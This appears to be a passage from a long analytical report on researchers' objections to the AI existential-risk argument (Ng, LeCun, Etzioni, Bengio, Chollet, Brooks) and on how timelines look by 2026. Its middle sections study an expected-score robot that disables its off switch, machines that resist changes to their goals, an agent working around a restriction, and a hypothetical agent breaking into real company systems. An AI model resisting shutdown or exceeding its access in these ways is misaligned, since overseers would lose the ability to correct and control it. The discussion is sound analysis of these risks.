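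The result depends on how the survey's authors put the question. They gave half the respondents a date and asked for a probability, and those researchers gave median answers of 10 per cent at 20 years and 30 per cent at 40. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, combined both groups into an average forecast of 10 per cent within 9 years and 50 per cent within 45. The same straight-line method gives these chances of being late:

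| Forecast | Start at once | Start 15 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents chose the year | 26% | 50% |
| Respondents chose the probability | 15% | 30% |
| Average forecast | 28% | 44% |

A 15-year delay therefore adds between 15 and 24 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower than the chance of being unprepared if people sometimes got lucky or if HLMI turned out to be easy to control.

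Someone who was certain of Ng's dates would put every number in the table close to zero. But Ng wasn't certain, and even a small amount of doubt leaves part of the problem in place. For someone who is 80 per cent sure that HLMI is centuries away and otherwise accepts the figures in the first row, the delay still adds about 5 points (a fifth of 24). Another commenter in the LessWrong thread described MIRI's position as being that uncertainty means "we should not be confident we have all the time we need".

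The assumption that Ng would reject is that work done in the first 15 years counts. Let *f* be the share of that early work that turns out to be useful, and suppose that later work is fully useful. An early start then saves 15*f* years, and with the first row's figures the chance of being late is

50% − 24% × *f*.

If all the early work is useful (*f* = 1), the chance is the original 26 per cent. If a third of it is useful, the chance is 42 per cent. If none of it is, starting early does not help and the chance stays at 50 per cent, however worrying the dates are.

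Ng's best objection was "I don't know how to productively work on that". It does not depend on a forecast, so someone who expected HLMI in 30 years could accept it too. In a LessWrong discussion of his interview, one commenter thought the statement seemed accurate even to someone who had looked into the subject, but added that Ng had not considered whether the problem might be worth working on unproductively. The commenter who described MIRI's position summed up Ng's short objection as not seeing "a fruitful open problem".

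Some evidence supported his view in 2015. MIRI, the organisation that had worked on the problem longest, favoured AI built from precisely specified algorithms. The most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and much of MIRI's early mathematics probably has little direct use for them. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had clearly stated the problem of specifying objectives in 1960 and that nobody had solved it since. They meant this as a reason to work on the problem now, but it could also suggest that knowing about a problem decades in advance does not help much.

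On the other hand, *f* does not have to be large to justify starting early. If a tenth of the early work is useful, starting at once lowers the chance of being late by 2.4 percentage points, which is a lot if the possible harm is human extinction and only a few people have to do the work. Some early tasks, such as training researchers or finding out which proposed solutions fail, also depend less on how the machines will work. Ng's comparison makes *f* look like zero because almost nothing anyone could do today would help with crowding on Mars, but he did not show that the same was true of AI.

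Waiting for one of Etzioni's warning signs is likewise safe only if the sign comes early enough to leave time for the work, which in this example means 25 years before HLMI. He gave a reason to think self-driving cars would come before human-level AI, but it does not show how long before.

### Jobs, weapons and misuse

Ng took the threat to jobs seriously. At the San Francisco conference he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income, with the government paying people a living wage. He doubted that the United States was ready for one and thought that paying people to study might work better. On Quora he wrote that the people who create AI should take responsibility for solving the problems they cause. He kept the same priorities for years, and in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* he still distinguished real harms from speculative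 worries about "evil sentient killer robots".

Others thought different problems should come first. The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?* recommended worrying about climate change and weapons of mass destruction. LeCun told Reddit users that society would need rules to protect privacy and prevent people from misusing AI. The 116 signatories of the letter to the United Nations wanted governments to deal with autonomous weapons.

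In 2015 all of these problems were easier to work on than superintelligence. Automation had displaced workers before, so economists could study the effects and governments could try out remedies. Diplomats who wanted to ban a weapon could learn from earlier treaties. Someone choosing a career could reasonably prefer a problem that had known methods and harmed people who were already alive.

Ng used this argument in a modest form and a stronger one. When he said that he did not mind other people forming committees, he was claiming only that his own time was better spent elsewhere. That claim is hard to fault and compatible with the AI risk argument, whose supporters needed some researchers, but not all, to work on the problem. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander doubted that this was a controversy in the usual sense, since both camps could accept that a few people should start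 on the problem while everybody else stayed calm.

In his Quora answer, Ng made the stronger claim that fear of AI was taking resources from better uses. That requires resources that could go to either problem. A machine learning researcher who declined to study AI risk would probably have studied another question in machine learning, not the design of a basic income. Politicians' attention is easier to divert, and Ng may have been right to worry about it, but he named no policy that had suffered. The Conversation's article contains some evidence against him. It describes a recent report on AI by the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which focused on economic, social and ethical concerns.

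Etzioni had a related complaint, that gloomy predictions often ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called the argument nonsense. They wrote that a nuclear engineer who analyses meltdowns is not failing to consider the benefits of cheap electricity. This rebuts the charge of ignoring benefits, but it doesn't address the separate argument that alarm about AI would delay them.

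The ranking of these problems also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. One commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that people got burnt after learning to make fire, but that this was no reason to stop using it until somebody had proved it safe. Another replied that fire does not improve its own functioning. If AI is like fire, or like LeCun's indoor plumbing, people can learn from accidents, and present harms should come first. If a single failure could be irreversible, even a small chance of it might deserve some attention now, provided the work might help.

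### The dates ten years later

HLMI had not arrived by December 2026, and none of the 80 AAAI fellows had expected superintelligence within ten years. The average forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence is unsurprising on that forecast too.

For a few years, expectations moved slightly in the sceptics' direction. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, found no significant change from 2016. Among people who answered both surveys, the average forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second.

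Recent forecasts are much earlier than Ng's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a somewhat easier milestone than HLMI: AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

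The same forecasters predicted when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. By December AI agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although 80 per cent reliability is a stricter standard.

Forecasters who specialise in the subject tend to expect faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Full automation here means AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

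"Hundreds of years" therefore looks like a large overestimate, although nobody can be sure until human-level AI arrives. LeCun's "decades" has held up better. He still doubts the current approach, and in January 2026 he warned that the industry's focus on language models was leading to a "dead end" (NYU Courant, 2026).

Later progress weakened Ng's technical reason for doubt. He wrote on Quora that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs human-labelled data. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data but said nobody could predict when it would come. Within a few years, researchers were training language models mainly by having them predict the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text, and those models led to the systems of 2026.

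## Claims that AI does not work the way the argument assumes

Several researchers thought the AI risk argument was wrong about how AI would develop and behave, whenever it reached human level. They objected that intelligence does not give a machine aims of its own, that AI improves too slowly to escape its builders' control, or that computers are not about to become conscious or evil. The last objection is to a claim that Bostrom and Russell had not made.

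### Whether an intelligent machine would have its own aims

Etzioni answered Musk and Hawking in a December 2014 essay. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes extracts in which he wrote that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought an AI system was as unlikely to act for its own purposes as a calculator was to start "making its own calculations". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quotes a longer passage, in which he says the other side assumes that free will comes with intelligence and that a smart computer will therefore "create its own goals".

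A month later LeCun drew the same distinction in an interview for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He also remarked that most people who asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". That remark is about credentials, but elsewhere he argued from how AI works. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger, reproduction and self-preservation. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that the survival instinct came from evolution, which machines never went through.

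Together these remarks make a good argument. People fear death and seek power partly because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Cleverness is a separate trait and would not by itself make a machine resent its owners. Companies also have little reason to add such drives. Ramez Naam, the technologist and novelist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, asked who would want a self-driving car that might demand a raise.

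The usual reply is that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to survive. Russell's example was a robot told to fetch coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". MIRI's answer to the Edge.org contributors used the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers would help it, and so would removing anyone who might interrupt it. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it is more likely to produce digits of pi if it keeps that goal.

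A robot that maximizes its expected score may disable its off switch even if it has no fear of death. Suppose it gets 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, and the only thing that can stop it is a person who switches it off on the way, with probability *q*. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − *q*. If it disables the switch first, losing *c* points to the delay, its expected score is 1 − *c*. Disabling the switch is better whenever *q* > *c*. With a 5 per cent chance of being switched off and a loss of 0.01 points, the expected score is 0.95 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it.

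Etzioni's point about goals is compatible with the AI risk argument, because the robot causes trouble by pursuing the goal it already has, without ever creating one of its own. Scott Alexander complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that critics were offering "smart computers won't create their own goals" as reassurance, when anyone who had read Bostrom would know that "this is exactly the problem".

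But the calculation also shows that the reply applies only to a robot that knows the switch exists, can disable it, and chooses its actions by predicting their results. A calculator does none of this. Russell called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false", which is fair for a machine that plans in this way but too strong as a claim about every machine with a task. A designer could also subtract a penalty *d* for touching the switch. The robot would then leave the switch alone unless *q* > *c* + *d*, and a penalty of 0.1 would be enough in this example.

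In a December 2014 LessWrong thread, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, readers argued about how much a calculator differs from a planner. One commenter thought the difference was trivial, because a program that can solve any problem becomes an agent once somebody puts it in a loop that feeds in the state of the world, carries out the answer and repeats. Another wanted to believe this but thought supporters would have to show it "with a lot more rigor", and that telling paperclip stories instead gave Etzioni an excuse not to be persuaded. A third mentioned that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, so the subject was not new to him.

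LeCun later accepted much of the mechanism. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a case of "value misalignment" with no evil involved. He said a machine with an objective and no constraints will do damaging things to achieve it. His remaining disagreement with Russell was about how hard it is to add the constraints. In a Facebook post reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), LeCun argued that a robot takeover would require many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* reports his later view that designers can make a guardrail part of the objective.

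In the coffee example, that means choosing a large enough *d*. Setting one penalty for one switch is easy, but a machine with many possible actions needs a suitable penalty for every harmful one, including those nobody has thought of, and Russell expected designers to miss some. LeCun also expected mistakes, and in a 2019 discussion quoted by AI Impacts, he pointed out that early jetliners lost their wings. But he disagreed that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. His comparison works if the early mistakes are survivable and people can correct them.

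The comparison with a calculator is less convincing now that companies build autonomous AI on purpose. LeCun's own research aims at systems that can "plan actions" to fulfil an objective, as he put it in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He still thinks today's agents mostly cannot predict the results of their actions. At an event reported by Brown University (2026), he said acting without such predictions "might be dangerous".

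An agent that worked around a restriction to finish its task would fit the reply to Etzioni fairly well, since getting past an obstacle is useful for almost any task. But a model could learn to do this in training without making a calculation like the robot's. Even if it happened often, that would not show whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off.

### Whether AI could improve suddenly

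Popular Science also quoted Vicarious, an AI start-up, as saying, "Artificial superintelligence isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident." Its co-founders, Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, both answered the magazine's questions. Musk had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on AI, and the magazine concluded that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence. Bengio told the same reporter that researchers would be baffled if they could build a machine as intelligent as a mouse in the near future.

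A year later, Bengio gave his reasons to Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. He said recent successes came from many years of small advances, some as mundane as more data and faster computers, and not from the sudden discovery of a "magical recipe". When Knight asked about AI that starts improving itself and becomes hard to control, Bengio replied that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said a machine does improve itself by learning from millions of examples, "but very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". People still had to label huge numbers of street images to teach a self-driving car what a pedestrian looks like.

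This was an accurate description of machine learning in 2016, but it only partly answers I. J. Good's argument. Good imagined machines doing the work of the engineers who design machines. A system might need months and millions of examples to learn to program, but could then write programs very quickly. Slow training would delay such a system and each new version of it, but each version could still be much better than the last.

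François Chollet, who created the popular deep learning software Keras, made a much fuller case in his November 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) and thought Chollet mostly stuck to the arguments.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He wrote that human intelligence is specialised in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days.

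Yudkowsky replied that the theorem describes a world without patterns. If every possible sequence of coin flips is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the next flip is still 50-50, and nobody can learn anything. The real world is more regular, so broad learning methods work. One is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

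After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, without knowing the bias in advance. People can learn more kinds of pattern than the rule covers, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for a machine to stop at the human level. This is a good answer to the no free lunch theorem, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to get past that level.

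Chollet's second argument was that a mind can only do what its surroundings allow. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few chances to use that brilliance, and people with exceptional IQs today don't take over the world. Yudkowsky thought that differences among people were too small to be much evidence, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket is no evidence about humans. His favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and within three days it was far better than any person.

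But Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and every game ends with a clear result. Someone trying to build a better AI system has to run slow, expensive experiments and then decide whether the new system is better.

Chollet's strongest argument was about such bottlenecks. He wrote that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that it has long been improving its own tools without an intelligence explosion. Scientists build on earlier science, yet he thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He argued that when one part of a system improves, another part holds the system back. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady pace, but blamed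 human bureaucracy.

He also conceded that bottlenecks matter. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Even at that rate, a decade of research would take about ten weeks.

The two men were partly arguing about how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI system designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and each later gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. If *r* is less than 1, all the gains together add up to

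10 / (1 − *r*).

The total is 20 points if *r* is 0.5 and 100 points if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Chollet gave good reasons to expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, but they don't show whether the total would be small or enormous.

How fast AI improves itself is a separate question from how much it improves in total. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series is over within two years, even if the total gain is limited. If every improvement takes a year, people have time to study each new system before the next. Bengio's remarks about slow training concern speed, and they are probably a better reason for calm than Chollet's claim that an explosion is impossible.

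By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research, so Bengio's "That's not what we're doing" no longer describes the field. Progress has been fast but does not yet look like an intelligence explosion. AI's involvement alone does not show whether each improvement makes the next one larger or faster.

### What is left of the argument if progress is gradual

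Gradual progress would most weaken Bostrom's version of the argument. He argued that the first superintelligence might have no rival able to check it, which is much less likely if several laboratories advance in small steps at about the same pace. Gradual progress would also let people see what goes wrong in weaker systems. Alexander quotes McAllester, who took the danger seriously, as expecting that the early stages of general AI would be safe and would provide "an excellent test bed" for ways of keeping later systems friendly.

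Both problems that Russell described would remain even if AI developed slowly. An objective can still leave out something people care about, and a capable system would still have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. In MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell located the danger in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objective. Slow progress helps with the unpredictability if the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. It helps less if a system behaves well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. It also gives little protection if people hand over control gradually and cannot easily take it back.

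The objection is therefore a reason to think a catastrophe is less likely, and it weakens the case for starting work very early. It does not refute the argument, and some of the researchers who raised the objection didn't treat it as if it did. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said "Absolutely", although he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. LeCun wanted AI ethics panels like the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was widely used. Horvitz, whom the press often presented as a sceptic, said that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. He still thought the stakes justified some work, even if the chance of a catastrophe was small.

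Alexander concluded that the two sides disagreed mainly about whether it was safe to wait until the problem arose before dealing with it. A reader commenting under V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, similarly thought that Bengio's interview had thoroughly answered the fear of imminent extinction but had not addressed possible extinction later.

### Whether machines are becoming conscious or evil

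Ng, quoted in the Marginal Revolution post, said that most of the people he talked to did not think AI was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". LeCun wrote in his 2016 Facebook post that only an AI system "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" could take over the world. Brooks had also argued that a malevolent AI would need real intent.

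These claims are reasonable replies to a film or to Musk's talk of summoning a demon, but Russell's and Bostrom's arguments involve neither consciousness nor malice. Muehlhauser told LeCun that he didn't know of anyone who was concerned about malevolent AI.

Littman dismissed the idea of a robot that wakes up, but he apparently accepted a small version of the mechanism in Russell's argument. He wanted researchers to take seriously the danger that trading algorithms might crash the economy, or that sensitive power grids might overreact and cut off electricity to large areas. Either accident could happen without a conscious or hostile machine if a system with a lot of control reacted in a way its designers did not intend, as Knight Capital's software did in 2012.

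The confusion was common, at least among the critics who drew replies. Muehlhauser (2015) lists 19 such replies in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks today*, including some he added in later years, and labels most of them by topic. He labels nine "malevolence confusion" or "consciousness confusion", one of them with a question mark. He labels seven "timelines". Muehlhauser was a party to the dispute and chose both the replies and the labels, and some of the critics were philosophers or science writers. Still, the list suggests that the confusion came up about as often as disagreement over timelines.

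One likely cause is the questions that journalists asked. Fusion asked Ng about sentient AI. Knight asked Bengio whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", borrowing Musk's phrase, and Popular Science asked LeCun whether companies were keeping AI from running amok. None of these questions mentioned an objective that leaves something out. Bengio said that people see a machine produce some English, connect it with "all the science fiction we've seen", and become afraid. Yudkowsky, on the other side of the debate, wrote that about half the ride-share drivers who heard he worked on AI answered "Oh, like Skynet!", after the computer system in the *Terminator* films. He thought researchers had an understandable reason to be annoyed.

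The consciousness objection therefore needs its own category. It is an objection to substance, because it disputes a claim about how machines work, and it would be a good one against a technical paper that made the claim, but Bostrom and Russell did not make it. Researchers who heard the argument through headlines could honestly object to a claim it did not contain. Counting their remarks simply as objections to substance would obscure how much the presentation had contributed. Etzioni, at least, came to agree that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, as he wrote in his November 2016 reply to Dafoe and Russell.

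But misunderstanding cannot explain all of the disagreement. Russell complained that people had explained instrumental goals to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun kept disagreeing, later with the better argument about guardrails. He had not relied on the claim that machines would have no inner life, either. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said AI systems would most likely have emotions, but that these need not include jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation.

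A more careful form of the objection is that something without an inner life cannot really want anything, so talk of its goals is only a metaphor. Etzioni made a related point in a lecture at Stevens Institute of Technology, where he said that AlphaGo "doesn't even know it won". That is probably true, but AlphaGo still beat Lee Sedol. A program that reliably picks moves that lead to a win poses the same problem for its opponent whether or not it wants to win. The AI risk argument depends only on systems having goals in this sense, which means reliably choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome.

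The same would be true of an accident with an AI agent. Suppose its operators wrongly tell it that it is in a simulation, and it breaks into a real company's computers while carrying out its task. Investigators could explain the break-in by the task, the instructions and the agent's internet access, without deciding whether the agent was conscious. The break-in would not be evidence either way.

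## Objections to who was speaking, where and how

In February 2016 Bostrom presented the AI risk argument directly to AI researchers at the AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. Conitzer attended, and that May Prospect magazine published a version of his essay about the talk. The essay is the best contemporary account of why the field was reluctant to engage with the argument. Conitzer shared some of the sceptics' doubts, but he thought the people who know most about AI "cannot be complacent".

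### The reaction in Phoenix

Conitzer wrote that Bostrom, who spoke to an audience of mostly computer scientists, was more controversial than any other speaker in recent memory. In the social media reactions Conitzer saw, even people who called for open minds did not endorse Bostrom's ideas. The complaint that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility is purely an objection to presentation, because it would make no sense against a respected researcher's technical paper.

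During a panel on AI and unemployment, Etzioni said that the talk had no data. The remark drew supportive laughter, which Conitzer took as a sign of how keen the field was to avoid anything that looked like hype.

Dietterich had technical reasons for asking, on the same panel, what experiments could test the idea of an intelligence explosion. GiveWell, a charity evaluator looking into AI risk, had interviewed him two years earlier. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he did not rule out a chain reaction of self-improvement but saw no evidence that one was likely. One of his examples was CALO, a digital assistant that learned from experience and filled its disks after about a week. Testing the idea would require measuring whether each round of self-improvement makes the next one larger or smaller. Nobody could do that in 2016 because, as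 Khatchadourian had noted a few months before, no programmer had written code that could substantially improve itself.

At the end of the talk, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, compared the talk to greeting the discovery of DNA's structure with a list of all the ways to abuse it. The history of biology gives some support to this objection about timing. Watson and Crick published the structure in 1953, and biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of their research in 1975, soon after they had learned to splice genes. Conitzer called Vardi's point excellent but thought it was also a reason for concern. If AI develops in unexpected directions, some present fears will turn out to be unfounded, but there will also be dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

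### Why the field had become cautious

Conitzer traced the reluctance to the field's early promises. In 1955, the scientists who proposed the first AI workshop thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Two years later Herbert Simon, one of the participants, said that machines would reach human intelligence "in a visible future". But outside the laboratory, even picking up a ball took an overwhelming amount of computation.

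As the funding dried up, AI got a bad reputation among academics. Researchers call such a period an AI winter, and there has been more than one. Conitzer says that many machine learning researchers no longer wanted to be considered AI researchers. Once AI was popular again, the psychologist Gary Marcus said in Edge's *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* that people who now said they did AI would have said two years earlier that they did statistics.

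Most of those who kept the name moved to narrower problems. They did this partly for their reputation, but the narrow problems were also real obstacles, and solving them was useful. Planning software, for example, scheduled observations for the Hubble Space Telescope.

AI researchers win the respect of their peers through technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, and major AI conferences include very little philosophy. Conitzer's introductory course soon moved on from philosophical puzzles to programs that play games like Connect Four. At a workshop in Phoenix, the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked a panel that included Conitzer whether they would want a virtual assistant to be conscious. The question "had no takers". Conitzer thought the panellists were probably more unsure how to approach such ideas than unfamiliar with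 them.

During the conference, someone at another scientific meeting called for a tenth of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer expected that this would not make researchers who were already short of funds think more kindly of the people raising concerns.

In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, LeCun had drawn the same lesson from the AI winters, which he said had happened "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver" (excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*). He was criticizing journalists who wrote that deep learning works just like the brain, and was not discussing AI risk. But a headline about machines that might soon outthink everyone also overstates what AI can do, so a researcher who feared another winter had the same reason to dislike it.

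The decades of missed forecasts are a reason to doubt the argument, because they are evidence that human-level AI is harder than it looks. Researchers had also seen a computer beat the world's best chess players with special-purpose techniques that were little use for anything else, so they had learned not to read too much into one success. Conitzer wrote that they generally thought quite a few components of a superintelligence were still missing. But most of them had dismissed the work that led to deep learning, so their pessimistic forecasts had failed too.

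Researchers' other reasons for avoiding the argument applied whether or not it was true. Losing a grant, a good reputation or a year of technical results would hurt a researcher just as much if Bostrom were right. These pressures would have kept researchers silent either way, so their silence is poor evidence that they had examined the argument and found it wrong.

Russell had given a similar explanation in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said that AI risk had for years been a subject for science fiction and for a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some experts took warnings as an attack on their field by people who feared technology, and working on remote risks would also take time from their own projects. But the notes describe the lack of a technical framework as the key obstacle, and they suggest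 a retreat of a week or two at which about a dozen researchers could create one.

Russell also remembered running a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s. He came away thinking that few of his colleagues wanted to discuss what major advances in AI would lead to. Yudkowsky did not found his institute until 2000 and Bostrom's book was well over a decade away, so neither can have caused that lack of interest. Russell's standing as a respected insider had not been enough to overcome it.

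### Credentials

Brooks made the best-known objection to the credentials of those warning about AI at a robotics event at MIT in July 2017, two days after Musk had called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation. When the interviewer asked whether he agreed with Musk, Brooks named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as others who had issued such warnings, and said their common trait was that "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who do work in the field know how hard it is to get anything to work well enough to sell. The 2017 blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* reproduces his answer.

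The question had included Musk's name and conclusion but none of his reasoning, so it relied on his fame as a reason to worry. It is fair to answer an appeal to authority by asking whether the authority knows the subject. In his second sentence, Brooks also went beyond dismissing outsiders and named something they might lack, which is experience of how often AI fails. He developed the point that September in an essay on mistaken predictions (Brooks, 2017), where he observed that we judge what other people can do from how they perform a particular task. He thought this habit misleads us about machines, since a program can perform one task very well without the wider competence a person would have.

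The description did not fit everyone who was worried. Russell and McAllester both worked in AI. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, McAllester had written over a hundred publications and influenced the algorithms behind the chess computer Deep Blue. Brooks knew that some AI researchers were worried. In the September essay he criticised one, whom he left unnamed "as an act of generosity", for arguing at a major AI conference the previous month that the field needed ways to prove that machines share human goals.

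Brooks did not question this researcher's credentials, and he made two objections of substance that did not depend on the speaker being an outsider. He argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing. This argument is incomplete, because the machine might understand the trouble and still not care. He also called mathematical proof a vain hope, because large teams cannot even prove that hackers will never break into a program of 1,000 lines.

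Etzioni made a broader claim shortly after this period, according to a press report quoted in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018). He said that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The first point is an objection to credentials, while the second is a claim about how many researchers agree, which a survey can check. He had begun by arguing that existing systems were too limited to justify the worry.

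Optimists faced the same objection. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, LeCun said that Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity, had contributed nothing to the science of AI as far as he could tell. One reader of the excerpts thought this too harsh, since Kurzweil had built a machine in the 1970s that read printed text aloud to blind people. LeCun's remark suggests that some researchers distrusted grand claims from outsiders, including hopeful ones.

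Dietterich thought AI researchers might not be especially suited to questions of safety, and that other fields would have to contribute. He told GiveWell that the developers of jet propulsion, similarly, might not have been well placed to say whether people would use it to break speed records or to build bombers.

Journalists often made these exchanges sound more contemptuous than they were. In Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the phrase "siren call" and the statement that worries like Musk's "verge on hysteria" are the reporter's words. The blogger who reproduced Brooks's answer added that Brooks builds robots, "unlike the famous guys who fret most in public about them". Brooks had not put it that way. But the Axios reporter's paraphrase was close to Brooks's views, since he opened his September essay by complaining of "hysteria" about AI.

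### Tone and Terminator pictures

In Etzioni's September 2016 article about his survey of AAAI fellows, one unnamed fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger." The fellow wrote that Bostrom's institute existed to find threats to humanity and that Bostrom saw them everywhere, then compared him to Donald Trump. BioEdge reprinted the comment in *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, along with two others from the survey that were about substance. One was a prediction that superintelligence would most likely take centuries, and the other was a contrast between single-purpose programs and a brain that had taken millions of years to evolve.

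The insult implies an argument that someone whose job is to look for threats will probably report more of them than a neutral observer would, so his alarm is weaker evidence than it seems. This is a fair reason to discount Bostrom's confidence, but it applies equally to reassurance from people whose employers sell AI. It also doesn't identify a mistake in anyone's reasoning.

Dafoe and Russell complained in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni's article was an ad hominem attack on Bostrom "under the pretext of disputing his survey results". Etzioni apologised on 2 November. He wrote that he should not have quoted the fellow who compared Bostrom to Trump, that he had not meant to endorse the comparison, and that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He did not mention the word "scaremonger", but he agreed that everyone should avoid ad hominem attacks.

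Other complaints about tone were milder. In September 2017 John Giannandrea, who ran AI at Google, called the leap to talk of superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover* quotes him, but the phrase "scare tactics" comes from the headline. Khatchadourian reports a similar concern about alarm in 2009, when some members of the Asilomar panel seemed uneasy about meeting at all, because transhumanists had created much of the sense of urgency and the meeting might cause unfounded alarm.

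Giannandrea disputed the claim by calling it "unwarranted" and the decision to make it in public by calling that "irresponsible." Most objections to tone combine both kinds of objection, even when the speaker states only one. Calling a warning alarmist implies that the danger is smaller than the warning suggests, and the two sides disagreed about the size of the danger.

The annoyance at film imagery had less to do with Bostrom, since newspapers chose the pictures. Conitzer wrote that many AI researchers wanted to prevent road deaths or improve healthcare and were "a bit frustrated" to see every other news article about AI illustrated with a picture from *The Terminator*. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that he had never been keen on stories that merely present "wow" ideas. The critics used similar imagery themselves when Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex" and Ng of killer robots. Still,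 a researcher who had seen the same picture beside dozens of articles might reasonably have had little patience for a book on superintelligence.

The style of Bostrom's book could also put readers off. Khatchadourian thought parts of it "so extravagantly speculative that it is hard to take them seriously", citing a sentence that imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom was making a cautious point there, that such a number would not reveal what the AI could do, but a reader put off by the number could easily miss it.

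### Yudkowsky's institute

Machine learning researchers rarely commented in public on MIRI between 2014 and 2017, and none of the best-known sceptics seems to have objected to Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. When a Reddit user asked LeCun in 2014 about Yudkowsky's work, his answer was about timing.

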